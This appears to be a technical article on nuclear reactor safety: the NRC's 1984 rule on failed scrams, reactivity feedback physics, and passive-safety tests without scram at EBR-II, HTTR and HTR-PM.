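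In 1981 the NRC invited comments on three possible rules. Its staff wanted each plant to analyze its own response to a failed scram. A group of utilities proposed a fixed list of equipment for each type of reactor. The third proposal, from Commissioner Joseph Hendrie, relied mainly on a program to keep protection systems reliable. Minogue (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, reports that most utilities that commented preferred no rule. Many thought the risk was already low enough, and the utility group calculated that neither the staff's nor Hendrie's proposal was worth its cost.

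The plants' protection systems met approved standards and had redundant, independent channels, which was a reasonable argument for leaving the plants unchanged. The NRC staff replied that this protected them against separate random failures but not against a common-cause failure like the one that had just occurred at Salem. American reactors also used these systems about ten times a year.

The staff had been assuming 30 failures per million demands, and told Biden that counting Salem would roughly double this rate. Even at the original rate, a fleet of 100 reactors with ten demands each per year would have one failed scram about every 33 years. The staff expected only some of these failures to damage a core, and stressed that the estimates were very uncertain.

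The NRC later estimated 22 per million for Westinghouse plants, even with the improvements made after Salem, which suggests that the staff's figure was not too high. By then, however, unplanned trips were about a third as frequent.

### What the 1984 rule requires

The NRC issued its rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. It largely followed the utilities' approach and specified equipment by reactor type.

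| Reactor type | Additional ways to stop the chain reaction | Ways to limit the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse pressurized water | None | Separate automatic turbine trip and start of auxiliary feedwater |
| Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox pressurized water | Diverse scram system | Separate automatic turbine trip and start of auxiliary feedwater |
| Boiling water | Alternate rod injection and a boron injection system | Automatic trip of the recirculation pumps |

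A diverse scram system is a second route from the sensors to the rods, built from different equipment. Under Minogue's guidance, using breakers from another manufacturer was not sufficient by itself. The new route could use the same type of sensor as the old one, but it needed its own sensors and an independent power supply. It did not need spare channels, since it was a backup. It could require two votes out of two to trip, to limit spurious trips.

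Alternate rod injection uses separate valves to release the air that holds the scram valves shut, so it protects against a failure of the normal trip circuit or pilot valves. It would not have helped at Browns Ferry, where the scram valves had already opened. The useful backup there was boron, which works without the rods or the discharge pipes. The rule requires a flow equivalent to 86 gallons (325 liters) a minute of a 13% sodium pentaborate solution.

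At most existing plants, operators start the boron injection by hand. The staff had considered a larger, automatic system that would have reduced the remaining risk about sevenfold, but rejected it for those plants because it would have cost around $24 million each, much of it from downtime caused by installation or a false injection. Minogue estimated that the recommended changes would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant. The rule requires automatic injection only at newer plants and at those already built with it.

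After Salem, the staff also proposed a diverse scram system for Westinghouse plants, but the 1984 rule left it out. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the agency proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules in July 2026. It is unclear whether the revision would change the requirements for failed scrams.

### The driver card that kept the current on

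Westinghouse plants' lack of a diverse scram system soon became an issue again because of faults in the two undervoltage driver cards that control the trip breakers' coils. NRC's *Issue 115* reports five failures of these cards in an estimated 90 reactor-years. Workers had accidentally short-circuited a coil during testing or maintenance, which damaged a transistor on the card. The transistor failed in its conducting state, so the card could keep supplying voltage after a trip signal.

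NRC staff estimated the chance that a common cause would disable both cards as

βλT/2 = 0.01 × 0.00000317 × 720/2 ≈ 0.0000114

or about 11 in a million. Here λ is the failure rate of one card per hour, β is the share of failures with a common cause, and T is the time between tests, about 720 hours. The division by two reflects the assumption that a fault appears, on average, halfway between tests.

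The staff considered adding relays as a second way to cut the voltage, which would have cost about $25,000 per plant and reduced the estimated frequency of core damage from 8.9 to 4.7 per million reactor-years. Westinghouse instead added a fuse to the card. A short circuit now blows the fuse, which removes the voltage and sends the breaker a trip signal, so the same mistake leads to a shutdown.

The staff did not expect the fuse to reduce the risk as much as a second route would. Even so, the NRC closed the issue in 1989 without new requirements.

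## How a reactor core reduces its own power

If the control rods fail to drop, the physics of the core determines how much power it produces. Heating the fuel and coolant changes how many neutrons the core absorbs, how fast they travel and how many escape. A reactivity coefficient measures each effect as the change in reactivity per degree, or per unit of some other condition. When the coefficient is negative, the effect opposes a rise in power without sensors, wiring or a trip signal. The NRC's estimates for a failed scram at full power depended on the water's reactivity coefficient.

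### Fuel, water and steam

The fastest effect occurs in the fuel. Most of the fuel in a power reactor is uranium-238, which strongly absorbs neutrons in certain narrow bands of energy called resonances. Neutrons from fission pass through these energies as they slow down. In hotter fuel the uranium nuclei vibrate faster, which spreads each resonance over a wider band, an effect called Doppler broadening.

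Each resonance becomes less intense as it broadens, so broadening alone would not increase absorption. NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), a training text on boiling water reactors, explains that the increase depends on self-shielding. In cool fuel, the outer layer of a pellet absorbs most neutrons at the resonance energy, so few reach the uranium inside. In hot fuel, neutrons across a wider band of energies can be absorbed, and the outer layer shields the interior less. A typical coefficient is −0.00001 per degree Fahrenheit, or about −0.3 cents per degree Celsius (a cent is a hundredth of a dollar of reactivity). The effect is almost immediate because fission heats the fuel directly.

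Water's coefficient is typically ten times that of the fuel, but its effect is slower because heat takes several seconds to get from the fuel into the water. The coefficient's sign depends on the ratio of water to fuel, because water both slows neutrons and absorbs some of them. Losing some water weakens the chain reaction in a core with relatively little of it, but raises power in a core with too much, because the drop in absorption outweighs the drop in slowing. Designers choose a ratio that makes the coefficient negative in normal operation. According to the NRC manual, it can still become slightly positive in a cold boiling water reactor near the end of a fuel cycle, so operators must start such a core at a higher temperature.

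Steam bubbles, or voids, reduce the water's density far more than warming does. Each additional 1% of void typically removes 0.001 of reactivity, or about 15 cents, which makes voids the dominant feedback in a boiling water reactor at power. Operators use this feedback for routine control. Pumping water through the core faster sweeps out bubbles and raises power.

### Expansion in fast reactors

A fast reactor has no moderator, so its neutrons cause fission while still moving quickly. Most use liquid sodium as coolant. Many neutrons leak out of the core, so small changes in its dimensions affect its power.

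As the fuel heats, it lengthens, which spreads the same amount of fuel over a larger volume and lets more neutrons escape. This happens almost as quickly as the Doppler effect, and simple models estimate the reactivity change at around −0.1 cents per degree Celsius. The size of the effect is uncertain in metal fuel, which swells with use until it presses against its steel cladding. Once they are in contact, Argonne National Laboratory's *Net Reactivity*, part of a safety-code manual, calculates the joint expansion of fuel and cladding from the stiffness and cross-section of each.

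The steel plate that supports the fuel assemblies also expands, moving them apart and increasing neutron leakage. This takes longer because warmer coolant must first reach the plate and heat it. Above the core, hot sodium heats the control rods' drive shafts, which lengthen and push the rods slightly further in. If the reactor vessel later heats up and stretches, it can lower the core away from the rods and undo some of this effect.

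Uneven heating also bends the assemblies, which can move fuel closer together and add reactivity. In their calculations for Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, Chang, Mohr and colleagues assumed that bending added 2.5 cents of reactivity and that every other feedback was negative (*Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, 1987). These feedbacks are hard to separate because they occur together. Nguyen reports in *Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) Feedback Reactivity Components* that 1986 tests at the FFTF, a larger sodium-cooled reactor in Washington State, were the first there to measure the feedbacks from fuel expansion, rod movement, core expansion and bending individually.

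| Feedback | Typical size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler, boiling water reactor | −0.3 cents per °C of fuel | Almost immediate |
| Water temperature, boiling water reactor | −3 cents per °C of water | Seconds |
| Steam voids, boiling water reactor | −15 cents per 1% more void | Seconds after heating; faster after a pressure change |
| Lengthening of fuel, fast reactor | About −0.1 cents per °C of fuel | Almost immediate |
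| Warmer coolant at the core inlet, EBR-II | −0.7 cents per °C | Tens of seconds to minutes |

### The TRIGA pulse

TRIGA research reactors can safely exceed one dollar of reactivity because most of their feedback comes from the fuel. The IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text, explains that the fuel combines uranium with zirconium hydride. Much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is therefore inside the fuel and heats up with it.

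The hydrogen atoms vibrating in the zirconium crystal exchange energy with neutrons mainly in steps of 0.14 electronvolts, several times the energy of a typical slow neutron. In hot fuel, more of the atoms have this much vibrational energy to give up, so a passing neutron is more likely to gain it. The faster neutron travels farther and is more likely to leave the fuel element before a nucleus absorbs it. The water outside slows it again, and it may never return to the fuel. This effect accounts for about two-thirds of the feedback in a typical core with steel cladding, and extra leakage from the core and Doppler broadening supply the rest.

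To produce a pulse, operators bring the reactor to between 10 and 300 watts, then use compressed air to shoot one rod out of the core. In a pulse recorded in January 2003, ejecting the rod added $1.994 of reactivity. Power peaked at 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the steady limit of a small TRIGA, and stayed above half that level for 21.7 milliseconds. The pulse released about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and the peak fuel temperature was 259°C.

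The Fuchs-Nordheim model describes such a pulse by ignoring delayed neutrons and any heat that leaves the fuel. If r is the reactivity above one dollar, α the size of the fuel's temperature coefficient, l the lifetime of a prompt neutron and H the heat capacity of the fuel, then

temperature rise when power peaks = r/α

temperature rise by the end of the pulse = 2r/α

peak power = Hr²/(2αl)

In the 2003 pulse, r was about 0.007. With a typical α of 0.0001 per degree Celsius, the average fuel temperature would rise by 70°C before power peaked and by 140°C in total. The hottest fuel would heat up more than this, which is consistent with the recorded 259°C. The temperature keeps rising after heating has cancelled the excess reactivity because power is still high at that point. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Reactor Physics Pulsing* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which power falls while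 the fuel is still getting hotter.

The first TRIGA experiments showed that the fuel's own heating was enough to reduce the core's power. *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor* (Stone, Sleeper and colleagues, 1959) reports adding up to 1.6% of reactivity, more than two dollars, and reaching 250 megawatts without detectable boiling. According to the IAEA text, in safety tests in Idaho on cores with aluminum-uranium plates, $2.40 of reactivity damaged the plates and $3.60 violently destroyed the core, while standard TRIGA fuel can withstand repeated pulses of $4.00.

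Even TRIGA fuel has a limit, because inserting more reactivity raises its peak temperature. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a TRIGA safety analysis, uses the same model to find the largest pulse that keeps the fuel below 1,100°C. The designers therefore had to match the feedback to the reactivity available. Simnad, Foushee and West (1976), in *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA Research Reactors*, say the aim was a core that could survive the sudden insertion of all its excess reactivity.

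### A balance for slower changes

Most disturbances at a power plant take seconds or minutes, and reactivity stays close to zero as power and temperature adjust. The Chang paper uses a quasi-static approximation for such changes, which treats the reactor as if it moved from one steady state to another. Measured from normal full power, the balance is

A(P − 1) + B(P/F − 1) + CδT + ρ = 0

P is power and F is coolant flow, each as a fraction of its normal value. P/F is proportional to the coolant's temperature rise across the core. δT is the change in coolant temperature at the core inlet, and ρ is reactivity from any outside cause, such as a moving rod.

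The coefficients A, B and C are normally negative. A is the feedback from power alone, which arises mainly because the fuel is hotter than the coolant around it. B is the feedback from the coolant's temperature rise through the core. Both are measured in cents or dollars of reactivity. C is the feedback per degree of change in the coolant's inlet temperature, which shifts the temperature of the whole core. A and B together give the power reactivity decrement, the reactivity that operators must add to bring a hot reactor from zero to full power. The core regains this reactivity when power falls.

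The balance gives a quick estimate for a loss of heat sink, in which the plant stops removing heat from the sodium but the pumps keep it moving through the core. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, give EBR-II a power reactivity decrement of $0.30 and an inlet coefficient of $0.004 per degree Fahrenheit. With F = 1 and ρ = 0, power reaches zero when

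0.30 − 0.004 δT = 0, so δT = 75°F (42°C)

The sodium entering the core therefore needs to warm by only 42°C to stop nearly all fission. When the operators of EBR-II ran this experiment in April 1986, the rise was about 45°C. The 42°C figure is consistent with a coefficient of $0.0072 per degree Celsius, and Chang and colleagues give about $0.007. The paper also gives the coefficient as $0.0022, but this is a conversion slip that would imply a rise of 136°C.

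### Why oxide and metal fuel behave differently

A strong Doppler effect helps when something adds reactivity, because a small rise in fuel temperature is enough to cancel it. In a loss of flow it works the other way. Power falls, the fuel cools toward the temperature of the coolant, and the Doppler effect gives back reactivity. The coolant must then become hotter to offset that gain. If the inlet temperature stays constant and no rod moves, the balance becomes

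P/F = (A + B)/(AF + B)

As flow approaches zero, this ratio approaches 1 + A/B. A core with a large A relative to B therefore ends up with much hotter coolant.

The table applies the balance to two simplified cores. The first resembles EBR-II, with A = −3 cents and B = −27 cents. The second has the same B, but its A is −63 cents, which triples the power reactivity decrement. Both have an inlet coefficient of −0.72 cents per degree Celsius and a normal coolant temperature rise of 102°C, as in EBR-II.

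| Disturbance without a scram | Core with small A | Core with large A |
|---|---|---|
| A rod adds 10 cents | Power settles at 133% | Power settles at 111% |
| Heat sink lost | Inlet warms by 42°C | Inlet warms by 125°C |
| Flow falls to 5% | Power 5.5%; coolant rise 113°C | Power 15%; coolant rise 304°C |

Metal fuel conducts heat well, so it runs only moderately hotter than the coolant and adds back little Doppler reactivity when it cools. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside. Its high melting point lets it tolerate this, but by one estimate it stores about three times as much Doppler reactivity as metal fuel. Planchon and colleagues concluded that oxide cores respond much less favorably to both kinds of cooling loss. They found that at least 85% of the power reactivity decrement in EBR-II varied with the power-to-flow ratio (P/F).

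The equation does not cover the first minutes of a loss of flow, when the coolant can overheat before the reactor's power falls. *Summary of Advanced LMR Evaluations* (Van Tuyle, Slovik and colleagues, 1989) examined this for two American designs with metal fuel, PRISM and SAFR. Its independent calculations agreed closely with the designers' and showed significant margins for PRISM in the three basic accidents. But PRISM relied on stored energy to keep its four pumps turning for a while after a power failure. If one pump lost this supply and the rods also failed, the margin was almost zero.

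SAFR had smaller margins than PRISM because it ran hotter, which gave it a thermal efficiency of 40%, compared with PRISM's 32%. Its designers also relied on the control rod drives expanding quickly to help reduce power. Van Tuyle and colleagues pointed out that this created a possible common-cause failure, because jammed rods could both prevent a scram and weaken the feedback meant to replace it.

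### Feedbacks that increase power

Sodium slows neutrons slightly and scatters some back into the core. If it boils away, more neutrons escape, which reduces reactivity. The remaining neutrons are faster, and the fissions they cause release more new neutrons, which increases reactivity. Leakage matters more in a small core, so losing sodium there usually reduces reactivity. In the middle of a large core, few neutrons are near an edge, so losing sodium can add a lot of reactivity, and boiling would then raise power just as cooling failed.

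EBR-II's core was unusual because it had a strongly negative sodium void effect and a very small Doppler effect, and Van Tuyle and colleagues cautioned against simply extrapolating from it. Wade and Fujita were more optimistic in *Trends Versus Reactor Size of Passive Reactivity Shutdown and Control Performance* (1989). They compared about 24 designs producing 400 to 3,600 megawatts of heat and concluded that large metal-fueled cores could keep the favorable ratios between the power, flow and inlet coefficients. Those ratios apply to a core that stays within its normal range of behavior, with liquid sodium in every channel. A core can therefore have favorable ratios and still have a positive void effect, which makes it more important that the sodium never boils. The American Nuclear Society's *Achieving passive safety in even large SFR cores* still describes positive coolant feedback as the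 main obstacle to scaling up the passive safety of small fast reactors.

Designers can change the sign of the feedback through the size and shape of the core or the choice of coolant. A flatter core leaks more neutrons, which favors negative feedback but requires more fissile fuel. According to the IAEA's *Passive Shutdown Systems for Fast Neutron Reactors*, lead-cooled designs have a negative coolant temperature coefficient because of lead's nuclear properties and the larger amount of coolant in the core. In water-cooled reactors, the main choices are the ratio of water to fuel and the amount of dissolved boron. Chernobyl-type reactors use graphite to slow neutrons, so when their cooling water turns to steam, the main effect is the loss of a neutron absorber, which raises the power.

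### Low power is not shutdown

The feedback moves the reactor to a lower power but does not lock it there, which is why Van Tuyle's group put "shutdown" in quotation marks. The reactivity it removes comes back when the core cools. If the inlet of EBR-II warmed by 42°C and then cooled by 21°C, with full flow and the rods unmoved, the reactivity balance gives 50% power. If the inlet cooled to its original temperature, the reactor would return to full power. The IAEA adds that in most liquid-metal fast reactors, the temperatures needed to hold power down would soon damage the structures that contain the sodium. Such a plant still needs absorbers in the core.

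Water-cooled reactors have the same problem. At the typical coefficient in the NRC manual, cooling the water by 100°F (56°C) adds 0.01 of reactivity, or about $1.50. These reactors are also affected by xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs slow neutrons very strongly and normally removes about 0.03 of reactivity, or $4.60. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which continues after power drops, when few neutrons remain to destroy the xenon. The xenon concentration therefore rises for 7 to 11 hours, then falls as the xenon decays with a half-life of 9.2 hours. If only heat and xenon are keeping a core below critical, it can become critical again a day or more later without any change to the controls. Xenon has little effect in fast reactors because it absorbs few fast neutrons.

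The required shutdown margin allows for both effects because it is calculated for a cold core without xenon and with the most effective rod stuck fully out. Feedback provides no such margin, although it can give operators time to insert the rods or inject boron. TRIGA operators also don't rely on feedback alone to end a pulse. It reduces the power to a comparatively low level, and an automatic scram shuts the reactor down after a few seconds.

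### What a controller can still change

No command can turn off Doppler broadening or stop steel from expanding, but a controller can still use these feedbacks to change the reactor's power. Because power in a metal-fueled core follows coolant flow, Chang and colleagues proposed running EBR-II between 40% and 100% power with its rod drives switched off, using only the pumps and turbine valves. But a controller that pumps in too much cold coolant will also raise the power. Chang and colleagues judged the worst controller failure to be a runaway increase in flow through the secondary sodium loop, which would cool the core inlet. At low power and low flow in the core, this failure could overheat the reactor if the trip also failed, though slowly enough for operators to intervene.

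Control rods can add reactivity faster. Planchon and colleagues found that withdrawing one during a loss-of-flow test could easily overpower the feedback, so the operators cut power to the rod drive motors but kept the scram available. For future plants, Chang's group favored giving the rods so little reactivity that even full withdrawal could not raise power to an unsafe level. A controller's commands could not change this limit because it would be part of the core's design.

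## Tests that cut the cooling of running reactors

According to the reactivity balance, power will fall in a core with suitable feedbacks when it loses cooling. Engineers have checked this on running reactors by stopping the coolant and preventing the usual scram. The best-known tests took place at EBR-II on April 3, 1986, and Japanese engineers ran a similar one on a gas-cooled reactor in 2024. Chinese tests in 2023 used much larger reactors, but their control rods went in.

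### Working up to full power at EBR-II

EBR-II could produce 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core, main pumps and heat exchanger sat in a tank of about 340 cubic meters of liquid sodium. Two pumps pushed sodium from the tank through the core and on to the heat exchanger, where a secondary sodium loop picked up the heat to make steam. A small auxiliary pump, with a battery as backup, helped keep sodium moving after a shutdown.

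The test program included nearly sixty tests from 1984 to 1986, according to *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program*, an Argonne report on a safety code. In one, on June 20, 1984, operators simultaneously cut power to every sodium pump and scrammed the reactor. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, report that natural circulation of the sodium kept temperatures acceptable. To limit the decay heat, the staff had run the reactor at full power for less than two hours beforehand.

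The staff then ran 19 loss-of-flow tests without a scram. The first six, in May 1985, started from 16.7% of full power and 19% of full flow. With so little flow, the sodium heated up almost as much in the core as it did at full power, so these runs were realistic low-power trials. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* explains that the low power kept the fuel well below the temperature at which it forms a low-melting alloy with its cladding. Later runs started from 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% power.

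The early runs confirmed that the peak temperature depends heavily on how quickly the pumps stop. If the flow falls slowly, the structures around the fuel have time to warm up and expand, and power can follow the flow down. Planchon and colleagues list the predictions for each run. Three of the full-power runs, all with the secondary pump tripped, show the effect:

| Run | Time for main pumps to stop | Auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
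|---|---|---|---|
| Test 37 | 600 seconds | Off | 604°C |
| Test 39 | 300 seconds | Off | 672°C |
| Test 45 | 95 seconds | On battery | 802°C |

These temperatures, including the 802°C figure, were calculated for the hottest fuel pin with an allowance for uncertainty, not measured in the reactor. The prediction for test 45 was well above the plant's normal limit of 715°C for this kind of disturbance. To justify a higher limit, the staff heated fuel in furnaces and worked out how long it could survive at each temperature. They then ran one assembly in the reactor at a high temperature until a pin failed. The cladding split above the fuel and released some fission gas, but the fuel had lasted longer than the furnace data suggested.

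### April 3, 1986

About 60 visitors, including 13 foreign specialists, watched the final tests, according to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*. Test 45 came first and simulated a station blackout, the loss of all alternating current at the plant. The reactor was producing 60.0 megawatts when operators opened the breaker that supplied the main and secondary pumps. The main pumps slowed to half speed in about 7 seconds and stopped after about 95 seconds.

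Flow fell faster than power, so the sodium in the core became hotter. The heat made the core expand, so more neutrons escaped and the fission power died away. Thermocouples in an instrumented fuel assembly, XX09, recorded temperatures close to the nominal prediction, and the test caused no damage. Planchon recalls on a page from Argonne National Laboratory that temperatures settled near normal operating levels within ten minutes. Nobody intervened until operators scrammed the reactor at the end of the test.

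They brought the reactor back to full power the same day for the second test, a loss of heat sink. This time they left the main pumps running and stopped the flow in the secondary loop. Hot sodium would have kept circulating by itself even with the loop's electromagnetic pump switched off, so they reversed the pump's voltage to hold the sodium still. They also blocked the dampers that would have opened automatically to cool the pool.

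*Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant* reports that the 45°C rise in the temperature of the incoming sodium essentially stopped fission. The temperature at the top of the instrumented assembly fell from the start, so the hottest part of the core needed no margin. The change was gradual because the pool is so large. Each cubic meter of sodium absorbs about 1.1 megajoules per degree, so warming the whole pool by 42°C takes about 16 gigajoules, or more than four minutes of the core's full output.

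The predictions were accurate partly because the staff had prepared carefully. Shortly before the final tests, they measured the reactor's response to small changes in power, flow and inlet temperature, and checked the pumps' coastdown before starting the reactor for each loss-of-flow run. Planchon and colleagues argued that the builders of new plants could use the same small, safe measurements to show how a reactor would behave in a severe accident. The data later became an international benchmark for computer codes. According to Sumner, 19 organizations from 11 countries took part in the benchmark project, which ended in 2016.

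### What the EBR-II operators kept and changed

In EBR-II's heat-sink test, the normal scrams for high power, low flow and high outlet temperature all remained active. In the loss-of-flow tests, operators bypassed the scrams that would have responded to falling flow and rising outlet temperature, but they could still drop the rods, and they added a new automatic scram. Idaho National Laboratory therefore overstated what the operators did when it described them as taking the reactor's "shutdown systems out of service".

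The new scram acted on high temperatures in XX09 and needed two votes out of four. The key switch that turned it on also bypassed the normal trips, so the bypass could not stay in place unnoticed during ordinary operation. The analysts had found that the higher-power runs needed this protection, because only a scram could have kept temperatures within limits if both pumps had stopped abruptly. In a low-power run, feedback alone would have been enough.

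For the most demanding runs, a computer also compared the pumps' speed with the intended curve and would have dropped a control rod if the pumps slowed too fast. This was meant to limit damage to the fuel so that the staff could repeat the test, and they did not count it as safety-grade protection.

The slow coastdown required new equipment. Each main pump took its power from a motor-generator set, a motor coupled to a generator through an adjustable clutch. If the electricity supply failed, the energy stored in the spinning set could keep the pump turning. In the June 1984 test the clutches lost power too, and the pumps stopped after 40 to 50 seconds. For test 45, upgraded controls saved some of the energy for the end of the coastdown, and the clutches kept their power supply. Planchon and colleagues state that the tests would have been impossible with the old controls.

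The core responded passively, but a working controller produced the 95-second coastdown that made the response tolerable. A plant with heavier rotating machinery could get the same result without a controller. Test 39 represented such a plant, although controls also produced its 300-second coastdown.

The most important precaution was cutting power to the rod drive motors, since a withdrawn rod "could easily overpower the reactivity feedbacks", according to Planchon's group. The plant's usual defenses against a runaway rod would not have worked, because the power and flow would already have been low when the rod began to move. The XX09 scram could have caught a runaway rod, but the staff preferred to prevent one.

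The tests therefore show how EBR-II behaved when its controller stopped acting, but not how it would behave if the controller kept acting and made things worse. For that case, the operators relied on removing the controller's access to the rods.

### Japan's HTTR

The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) in Oarai is a 30-megawatt, helium-cooled reactor with a core of graphite blocks. Each grain of its fuel is about a millimeter across and consists of uranium dioxide coated in four layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The coatings hold in the fission products, and the fuel's design limit is 1,600°C. Water-cooled panels surround the reactor vessel and absorb the heat it gives off.

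Between 2002 and 2006, HTTR's operators tested rod withdrawal by pulling the central pair of rods out by 20, 30 or 40 millimeters at powers of up to 24 megawatts. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that power rose, peaked, and settled at a new level without any correction from the control system. A faster withdrawal gave a higher peak, because the core's temperature lagged behind its power, but the final level depended only on the distance. A faulty or hostile controller could attempt a much larger withdrawal. The operators had cut power to the other 15 pairs of rods beforehand, and 40 millimeters is a small fraction of the core's 2.9-meter height.

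The loss-of-cooling tests are part of a joint project of seven countries under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. In December 2010, with the reactor at 9 megawatts, the operators stopped all the helium circulators and disabled rod insertion. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs HTTR, reports that the power stabilized by itself (JAEA, 2012). The 2011 earthquake and the safety review that followed delayed the next test until January 2022. It started from the same power, but this time the operators also stopped the panels' cooling system, according to JAEA's *Results of safety demonstration tests*.

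JAEA's *Success of Safety Demonstration Test in HTTR (High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor)* (2024) describes the full-power test, which began on March 27, 2024. Operators stopped all three circulators at 30 megawatts and left the control rods in place. The power fell below 1% in about 13 minutes. As the core cooled and its xenon decayed, reactivity rose, and the chain reaction restarted after about 14 hours. The power climbed to about 2.5%, heated the core again, and settled at about 1.2%. Operators scrammed the reactor at 16.5 hours.

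HTTR restarted without any command and then limited its own power a second time. This is the clearest experimental example of why a reactor at low power is not necessarily shut down. The EBR-II benchmark data cover only 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether the core would have regained reactivity as the sodium cooled.

The panels removed about 0.7 megawatts, more than the reactor was producing. Fission at 1.2% power produces 0.36 megawatts, and by the decay-heat formula, even a reactor that had run for a year at 30 megawatts would add only about 0.16 megawatts at that point. The vessel's surface cooled throughout the test and never approached its limit of 440°C. JAEA did not measure the fuel temperature directly, but its *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) summarizes an analysis in which the fuel settled at about 800°C.

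Calculations made before the test correctly predicted the sequence, including the restart, but gave a final power of under 1%. Analysts also used them to limit the test to 17 hours, which would keep the fuel below its normal operating limit of 1,495°C. Beyond that time, they expected the core to warm slowly without reaching 1,600°C, but the test did not run long enough to check this.

As in Idaho, the operators changed the protection system first. A selector switch put the plant into a special mode that stopped the drives from moving the rods, prevented anyone from restarting the circulators and closed the valves that add or remove helium. It also raised the temperature limit for a scram and delayed the low-flow trips for 17 hours, after which they would have ended the test if it was still running.

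### China's HTR-PM

The HTR-PM at Shidaowan in China's Shandong province has two reactors that drive one turbine. Their fuel grains are similar to HTTR's but sit inside 6-centimeter graphite balls that move slowly down through the core. Each reactor can produce 250 megawatts of heat. Operators tested them separately at 200 megawatts, on August 13 and September 1, 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation*.

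In each test they switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blower and the feedwater pumps, and isolated the steam generator. Heat then left the core by conduction, radiation and natural convection, and passed through the vessel to a cooling system outside it. IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor* reports that the reactor reached a stable temperature within 35 hours. The Tsinghua University researchers who designed the plant called this the first proof of inherent safety at commercial scale.

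*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an assessment by Germany's nuclear safety research organization, GRS, notes that the loss of cooling also triggered a scram. The shutdown rods entered the core, and the core's strong temperature feedback helped reduce the power. The tests therefore demonstrated passive removal of decay heat, but not that a reactor of this size can shut itself down without rods. With the rods inserted, the chain reaction could not restart as it did at HTTR.

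A smaller Chinese reactor with the same type of fuel provides some evidence on that point. In July 2005, operators of the 10-megawatt HTR-10 stopped its helium circulator at full power without a scram. Dong, Chen and colleagues later simulated the test. An HTR-PM reactor in the 2023 tests was producing 20 times as much heat.

Like the IAEA in 1991, GRS objects to calling a whole plant "inherently safe", since ruling out a meltdown removes only one hazard.

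### How the tests compare

| Test | Starting power | What operators removed | What still worked | Result | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, loss of flow, 1986 | 60 MW | Main and secondary pumps; flow-related scrams | Auxiliary pump on battery; powered clutches; special scram | Fission died away, with no damage | Feedback can replace a scram if flow falls slowly enough |
| EBR-II, loss of heat sink, 1986 | Full power | Secondary flow; automatic pool cooling | Main pumps; normal scrams | Inlet warmed by about 45°C; fission essentially stopped | Feedback can replace a scram when heat removal stops |
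| HTTR, 2010 | 9 MW | Circulators; rod insertion | Cooling panels | Power stabilized | Feedback and heat loss suffice at 30% power |
| HTTR, 2022 | 9 MW | Circulators; rod insertion; panel cooling | Heat loss from the vessel | Power stabilized | The reactor tolerates losing its panel cooling at 30% power |
| HTTR, 2024 | 30 MW | Circulators; rod insertion | Cooling panels; manual scram | Restart at 14 hours, then about 1.2% power | Feedback and heat loss suffice at full power for 16.5 hours |
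| HTR-PM, 2023 | 200 MW per reactor | Blower; feedwater; steam generator | Scram; helium pressure control; passive vessel cooling | Stable temperature within 35 hours | Decay heat can leave a commercial-size reactor without pumps |

All of these tests began with a planned fault in an otherwise sound reactor. The operators knew the state of the core, had calculated what would happen and could stop the test. A real accident could start with a second fault already present.

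### Size and power density

A reactor that sheds decay heat through its own surface cannot be arbitrarily large. If every dimension of a core doubles and its power density stays the same, the core produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface. Each square meter must then pass twice as much heat, and the middle of the core becomes hotter.

The designers of HTR-PM therefore limited the core's diameter and total power as well as its power density. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives a density of about 3.2 megawatts per cubic meter, roughly a thirtieth of that in a commercial pressurized water reactor. HTTR's is 2.5. At these densities, HTR-PM needs about 78 cubic meters of core to make 250 megawatts, while a pressurized water reactor makes 3,000 megawatts in about 31. The Shidaowan results do not carry over to a pressurized water reactor, because they depended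 on the graphite core's low power density and large mass.

This safety margin makes the electricity more expensive. The Tsinghua researchers estimate that HTR-PM's electricity costs about 20% more than that of China's pressurized water plants, and they hope mass production will close the gap. To build a larger plant, they would add reactors instead of enlarging them. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, says that designers commonly set the power of such a module at around 200 megawatts to make it inherently safe.

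Sodium-cooled reactors have much denser cores, and making them larger creates a different problem because boiling sodium can add reactivity in a large core. EBR-II produced 60 megawatts of heat, 2% of what a large power reactor produces. The FFTF was bigger and went through thirteen loss-of-flow tests without a scram, according to *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with FFTF Tests* (Thomas, Sumner and Moisseytsev, 2025). Nobody has run such a test on a large commercial sodium-cooled reactor.

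### Recent work and untested accidents

Much of the work from 2025 analyzes the existing tests. HTTR's three planned runs are complete, and OECD NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* explains that the members are using one of them to compare their computer codes. In licensing, regulators have to rely on such codes for accidents that no operator would cause deliberately. Dong reports newer tests at HTR-PM with power changes, turbine trips and reactor scrams. These tests examined how well the control system coordinates two reactors on one turbine, so they provide little evidence about what would happen without that system.

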